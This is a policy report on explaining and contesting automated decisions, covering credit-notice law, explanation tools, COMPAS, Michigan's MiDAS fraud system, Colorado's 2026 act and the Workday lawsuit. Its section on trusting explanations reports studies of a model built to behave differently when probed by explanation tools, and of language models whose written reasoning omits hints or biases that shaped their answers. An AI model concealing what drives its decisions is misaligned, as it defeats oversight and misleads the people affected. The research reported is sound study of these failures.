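Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. A creditor generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It may not simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so the argument over "solely" automated decisions does not arise.

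The regulation's official commentary suggests ways to identify the principal reasons from a score. In one, the lender compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose those people had an average income of 42,500 and one missed payment. Hofer got 32 points for income, against their 34, and lost 20 points for missed payments, against their 10. Missed payments would be the main reason, and income a much smaller one.

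But the commentary does not require the lender to say how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it says a notice can cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Hofer's notice could list late payments without saying that her file contained two, or that one would have been acceptable. She would have to find the mistake herself. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles her to a free copy of any credit report the lender used and lets her dispute errors in it. If she follows up, the two laws together can give her much of what a counterfactual would.

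Complex models can make it harder for lenders to give accurate reasons. In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, told lenders that they could not excuse vague reasons by saying their models were too complicated to explain. A second circular, in 2023, warned them against ticking the nearest item on a sample form if it was not the real reason. These circulars interpret the rules and do not bind courts. The bureau has also moved away from guidance in general, withdrawing 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it does not depend on the circulars.

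### Can anyone trust the explanation?

Hofer's score is easy to explain because the formula is short. When a model combines thousands of inputs, lenders often use a second program to estimate which ones mattered. A popular one, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs the model on all of them and fits a simple formula to the results. That formula serves as the explanation, but it may be wrong.

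In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that sorted real defendants from the COMPAS data by race alone, but ignored race on the artificial copies that explanation programs generate. The programs often identified harmless factors as the main reasons for the model's decisions. The experiment shows that a dishonest company could hide discrimination this way, though not that any company has. Honest companies have a milder problem, which is that different programs often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues found such conflicts on both COMPAS and credit data in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and reported that practitioners had no principled way to choose between the answers. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching to each explanation a standard card that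 states the explanation's limits, which would be more honest but would not correct a wrong explanation.

Language models can write reasons in fluent prose, which makes errors harder to notice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They added hints about the answer to exam questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

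Karvonen and Marks tested something closer to a consequential decision in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They asked several models to screen job applicants and varied the names to suggest different races and sexes. When the prompts included realistic details about the company, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or sex had affected the results. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, so the percentages may be out of date, but the studies show that a plausible account of a decision can omit something that caused it.

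It is better to test a model's explanation than to trust it. If a model attributes a refusal to missed payments, the lender can remove the missed payments and run it again. The lender can also change the applicant's name, which is how Karvonen and Marks found the bias. Rerunning the model shows directly what it decides in the changed case, though a language model may need several runs because its answers vary. The test shows whether a particular fact made a difference, which is what a person contesting a decision most needs to know, but it does not reveal how the model works inside. Only someone with access to the system can run the test, so Hofer would still depend on the lender or a regulator.

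### Does explaining cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders and courts should use models that people can read, rather than models that need a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, for example, one person in ten gets a wrong explanation.

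Rudin's example of a misleading explanation is ProPublica's finding that COMPAS gave black defendants higher scores than similar white defendants. The reporters fitted their own simple model to the scores, and she objects that a link between race and scores in that model does not prove COMPAS uses race. Her criticism does not apply to the false positive rates, which the reporters counted directly.

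Rudin calls it a myth that readable models predict less well when the data are meaningful facts, such as age, income or number of arrests. She cites a short set of rules for the Broward County defendants that predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant could check them in a minute.

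Dressel and Farid found something similar in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). They recruited people online and showed them short descriptions of Broward County defendants, giving sex, age and criminal history but not race. The majority view of about 20 people per defendant was right about reoffending 67.0% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same 1,000 defendants. The researchers then trained a model on only age and number of previous convictions. On the full set of defendants, this model was right 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS.

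All these figures come from ProPublica's files, which overcount reoffenders, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the percentages. Simpler methods did not remove the disparity between groups either. The online judges wrongly flagged 37% of black defendants who did not reoffend and 27% of white ones, although they did not know anyone's race. One would expect this from Chouldechova's formula when base rates differ.

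In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues disputed Dressel and Farid's favorable result for lay people. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each guess whether it was right, which judges rarely learn. Lin and colleagues reproduced the result under the same conditions, but statistical models did better than people when the feedback stopped or when both had more information. This weakens the case for replacing scores with human intuition, but it doesn't undermine the result for the two-variable model, which is itself a statistical score.

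It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond COMPAS. Rearrest is hard to predict by any method, so complex models offer little improvement there. They may help lenders more, because lenders have millions of repayment records. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), found that machine learning predicted defaults on American mortgages somewhat better than a traditional statistical model, though black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit. A small improvement can matter at that scale, since one more percentage point of accuracy across 100,000 applications means 1,000 more correct decisions. Rudin also concedes that good readable models can take more skill and computing effort to build.

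She suggests making companies justify the complexity of their models. Under her stricter proposal, nobody could use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performed equally well. Under the milder version, a company selling an opaque model would have to report how accurate a readable one was on the same task. Hofer's lender could make this comparison using its existing loan records, and a regulator could then judge whether any extra accuracy justified giving Hofer a less reliable explanation.

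## Do appeals and human review correct wrong decisions, and who is liable?

A person who finds a mistake in a decision still needs someone with the power to correct it. She may be able to appeal afterwards, or an official may check the program's output before anyone acts on it. For two years, Michigan let a program accuse people of unemployment fraud, and tens of thousands of the accusations were wrong. The accused had a right to appeal.

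### Michigan's MiDAS system

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The agency had come out of the recession badly short of money. In 2010 it owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan (2024). Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reports that a 2011 law shortened unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and paid for software to detect fraud. The agency hired three private companies to develop it.

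The agency never published the details of how MiDAS selected suspects. According to Undark, class actions alleged that the program relied on bad assumptions, such as accepting an employer's statement that a worker had quit when the employer had laid the worker off. Claimants also complained that it spread wages evenly across a quarter. Under that method, someone who earned $6,500 in six weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the seven in which she truthfully reported earning nothing.

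The agency then sent the suspect a questionnaire. If she did not return it, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, the program found her guilty of fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of the main federal case. Claimants told the court that many questionnaires went to online accounts they had stopped checking once their benefits ended, and that the agency never explained why it suspected them.

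The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment, so a person accused in a $2,000 dispute owed $10,000 plus interest. According to testimony to the Maryland General Assembly, the state could immediately take the money from wages and tax refunds. Courthouse News reported fines of up to $100,000 in extreme cases. The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

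According to the same testimony, a later review found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the program made alone were wrong. Robert Charette's article *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, adds 22,589 cases in which staff had some involvement, 44% of which were wrong. Together these rates imply about 44,000 false accusations. The better-known error rate of 93%, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier check of only some of the cases.

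More than four findings in ten were wrong even when staff had some involvement. That was about half the error rate for cases without staff involvement, but staff may not have caused the difference. Nobody assigned cases to them at random, and the ones they handled may have involved clearer evidence of fraud.

Claimants sued the contractors and the agency's staff. The federal appeals court first let the due process claim go ahead because the claimants alleged that the agency had taken their property without adequate notice or a chance to be heard beforehand. In 2023, however, a divided panel ruled for the agency's supervisors. The judges sharply criticised Michigan's use of the system, according to *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023), but held that the claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law, as they must to win damages from an individual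 official. In a separate state case, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the agency itself. The state agreed to pay $20 million, by which time some claimants had waited almost nine years.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar method from 2015 to 2019. It divided people's annual income evenly across fortnights and used those averages to claim that hundreds of thousands of them owed the government money.

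### Why the right of appeal did not prevent the harm

Appeals in Michigan usually succeeded for the people who filed them. The state's Auditor General found that only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal, as Michigan Public (2016) reported. But the Auditor General also found that the agency had never notified many of the people it accused. Someone who first learns of an accusation when the state takes her tax refund may already have missed the deadline for appealing. Blanche Jackson successfully appealed her fraud finding, but the state still said she owed $4,000.

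An appeal also corrects only one file. Every successful claimant showed that the program had made a mistake, but the agency did not switch off automatic fraud findings until August 2015. Citron had warned about this kind of mistake, which is repeated across cases.

People seldom appeal, even when they know about a decision and have a good chance of winning. KFF, an American health policy organisation, examined private Medicare plans in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. Out of 1,000 refusals, about 117 led to an appeal and 96 to a reversal. The 883 refusals that nobody appealed were probably more justified on average, since people with strong evidence have more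 reason to appeal, but many were likely still wrong. KFF counted all refusals, whether or not software played a part.

### Does a person in the process catch errors?

If most people will not appeal, it matters more whether an official catches mistakes at the start. Courts often assume an official will catch them, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did with COMPAS scores in *Loomis*.

Some evidence about how judges use risk scores comes from Virginia. In the 1990s its legislature asked for a way to keep the least risky 25% of prison-bound nonviolent offenders out of prison. From 2002, judges across the state received a risk score with a recommendation they were free to ignore. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after this change. They also compared defendants who scored just below the cut-off for a recommendation of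 leniency with those just above it, who should be alike in most other respects.

The scores influenced judges, who gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. But the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time. This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as high risk. Judges have long treated young people more leniently because they consider them less to blame, so they were applying a value that the score left out. Their leniency looks like an error only if the sole purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime.

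In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of another tool, the Public Safety Assessment. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. The court showed the assessment to the judge in a random half of cases, and the judge then decided whether to require cash bail or release the defendant on a signed promise to return.

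Such decisions are hard to mark as right or wrong, because nobody can see how a jailed person would have behaved if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues partly solve this problem in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025) by comparing randomly assigned groups, which should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the judge releases 700 who behave well in one group and 680 in the other. Then the judge must have been needlessly strict with about 20 more people in the second group, though nobody can identify them.

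Across 1,891 cases, showing the judge the assessment did not significantly improve decisions. Following its recommendations automatically would have made decisions worse, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who did not need it. The judge avoided many of the tool's mistakes but did about as well without it, so the result does not justify buying the tool.

Reviewers without a judge's experience may be easier to sway. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants, with and without help from a simulated AI system. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured applicants of one race, participants chose those applicants up to 90% of the time. The participants were not filling a real job and had nothing to lose by agreeing with the AI, so professional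 recruiters might resist it more, but recruiters also have less time for each application.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that the policies require people to tell a program's good advice from its bad advice, which they mostly cannot do. He also argues that the policies make flawed tools easier to adopt, because an agency can answer objections by pointing to the official who has the final say. If something goes wrong, that official takes the blame for a system that someone else chose. Before an agency adopts a tool, Green would require it to show that the tool is suitable and that the proposed oversight works in practice, and then to submit that evidence to the public for approval.

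The main reply is that review fails when it is done badly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, gives a good example of review working. Staff on a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a risk score for each call, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, which gave them information beyond the score.

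That reply limits Green's first criticism but supports his remedy, because conditions differ from office to office and someone has to check them. A reviewer who must clear 100 files in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. Agencies could test their reviewers as Citron wanted to test code, by slipping in cases with known wrong answers and counting how many they catch.

### What a refused applicant can do in Colorado

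Colorado is about to make human review a legal right in many private decisions. Ms Ortiz, an invented applicant, applies in March 2027 to manage a warehouse in Denver. The employer's software ranks 200 people, and a manager interviews the top 20. Ortiz comes 90th because a data broker's file leaves out a job she held for two years. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, gives her the following procedure:

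1. Before using the software, the employer must tell her that it will play a part in the decision. A prominent link near the application form is enough.
2. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the employer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain her rights and how to find out the software's name, its developer, and the types and sources of data it used.
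3. She can ask how to obtain her data and correct factual errors. She cannot demand correction of an opinion, a prediction or a score.
4. She can ask for a person to review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The act does not say that the employer must give reasons. The Colorado attorney general's proposed rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, August 2026), would add that duty. An employer would have to state the principal reasons specifically and disclose any score behind them. An employer that could not explain how its software influenced the decision would be breaking the law. Naming the data's sources would help Ortiz most, because she would learn which broker to contact. Companies may withhold trade secrets if they tell her they are doing so.

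The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the result, look at the underlying evidence, understand the main factors behind the software's output, and "not default to the system output". As written, these conditions answer much of Green's criticism, but an outside observer can't distinguish a reviewer who agrees with a ranking after careful thought from one who simply accepted it.

The words "commercially reasonable" may matter more. Reviewing all 180 rejected applications at half an hour each would take 90 hours, and the employer could call that unreasonable. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* explains that the August draft favoured review where a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need. Being refused a warehouse job may not qualify. The act sets no deadline for the review and has no rule for cases where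 someone else already has the job.

If the employer ignores Ortiz, she cannot sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he acts. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

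The rules were still in dispute in the autumn. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objections to a revised draft of 6 October. Under that draft, if a decision-maker saw the software's output and reached the same result, the state would presume that the software influenced the decision unless the company showed otherwise. Crenshaw says this penalises a reviewer who agrees with the software for independent reasons. The objection has some merit, but the hiring experiment found that people who see a recommendation often follow it. The company is also better placed than Ortiz to prove what its reviewer did. The Chamber also wanted companies to have at least a year to comply. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations",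 which makes action on a single complaint like Ortiz's unlikely. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January.

### The law Colorado gave up

The 2026 act replaced a broader one that Colorado passed in 2024 but never put into effect. The earlier act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment caused by software. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the new act drops that duty and the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, in which a company examines a system's likely harms.

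The repeal followed pressure from business and from Washington. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act on 9 April 2026, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. The attorney general agreed that month to suspend enforcement, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, and the governor signed the replacement on 14 May. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described the suit as continuing in October. President Trump had also signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, and GLACIS (2026) found that Congress had passed no law that would do so by June.

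Supporters of the narrower law can argue that companies know what it requires. An employer can send a notice and correct a file, but it may have to wait years for courts to decide what "reasonable care" means. Discrimination also remains illegal under older laws. The new act is wider in one respect, because it drops the 2024 act's exemption for employers with fewer than 50 staff. It passed with support from both parties, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

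Critics object that a single applicant cannot see a pattern. If the software rejected 90% of women and 80% of equally qualified men, each rejected woman would receive a notice with a plausible reason. Only someone who compared the whole pool would find the difference, and the act no longer requires anyone to do that. Michigan's experience supports the critics, since individual appeals left a shared fault in place for two years. The 2024 act was aimed at discrimination, however, so it might have missed an ordinary data error like the one in Ortiz's file.

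The new act might not cover a system like MiDAS. It applies to public benefits but excludes activities related to fraud prevention technology, and an agency could argue that software for finding benefit fraud falls under that exclusion. The agency would still owe claimants due process under the Constitution.

Other governments have set different rules. California's, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, require some businesses to offer either an opt-out or a human appeal, but they apply only when software makes the decision without meaningful human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone if they inform the person, hear their objections and offer human intervention. In the US, a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to test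 "high-impact" AI, assess its impact, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal.

### Who pays for the harm?

In Michigan, the state paid, but the supervisors who ran the system did not have to. When a private employer uses a vendor's software, the employer may blame the product it relied on, and the vendor may say that it never decided anything.

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing the vendor's side of that argument. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' "agent". According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she found it plausible that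 employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had argued that its system's effects would differ from one employer to another, but Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that she treated the use of the system to score and rank people as a single policy. Joining the claim helps with the problem Colorado leaves unsolved, because a group of applicants can look for a pattern that none of them could see alone.

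Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in the latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin let applicants from outside California sue under that state's discrimination law because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. The court has not yet decided whether any discrimination took place.

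Colorado's act deals with the same problem by dividing fault. If Ortiz sued for discrimination under the state's existing law, the court would assign each company a share of the fault. The developer would be liable only if the employer had used the software in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If the court awarded $100,000 and put 70% of the fault on the developer, Ortiz would generally have to collect $70,000 from the developer and $30,000 from the employer, and could lose the $70,000 if the developer went bankrupt. The act also cancels contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a powerful vendor cannot use a contract to pass its share to its customers.

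Both routes require proof of discrimination. If the software ranked Ortiz 90th only because of a missing job, and the same thing happened to men and women of every age and race, she would get no compensation under either Mobley's theory or Colorado's rule on fault.
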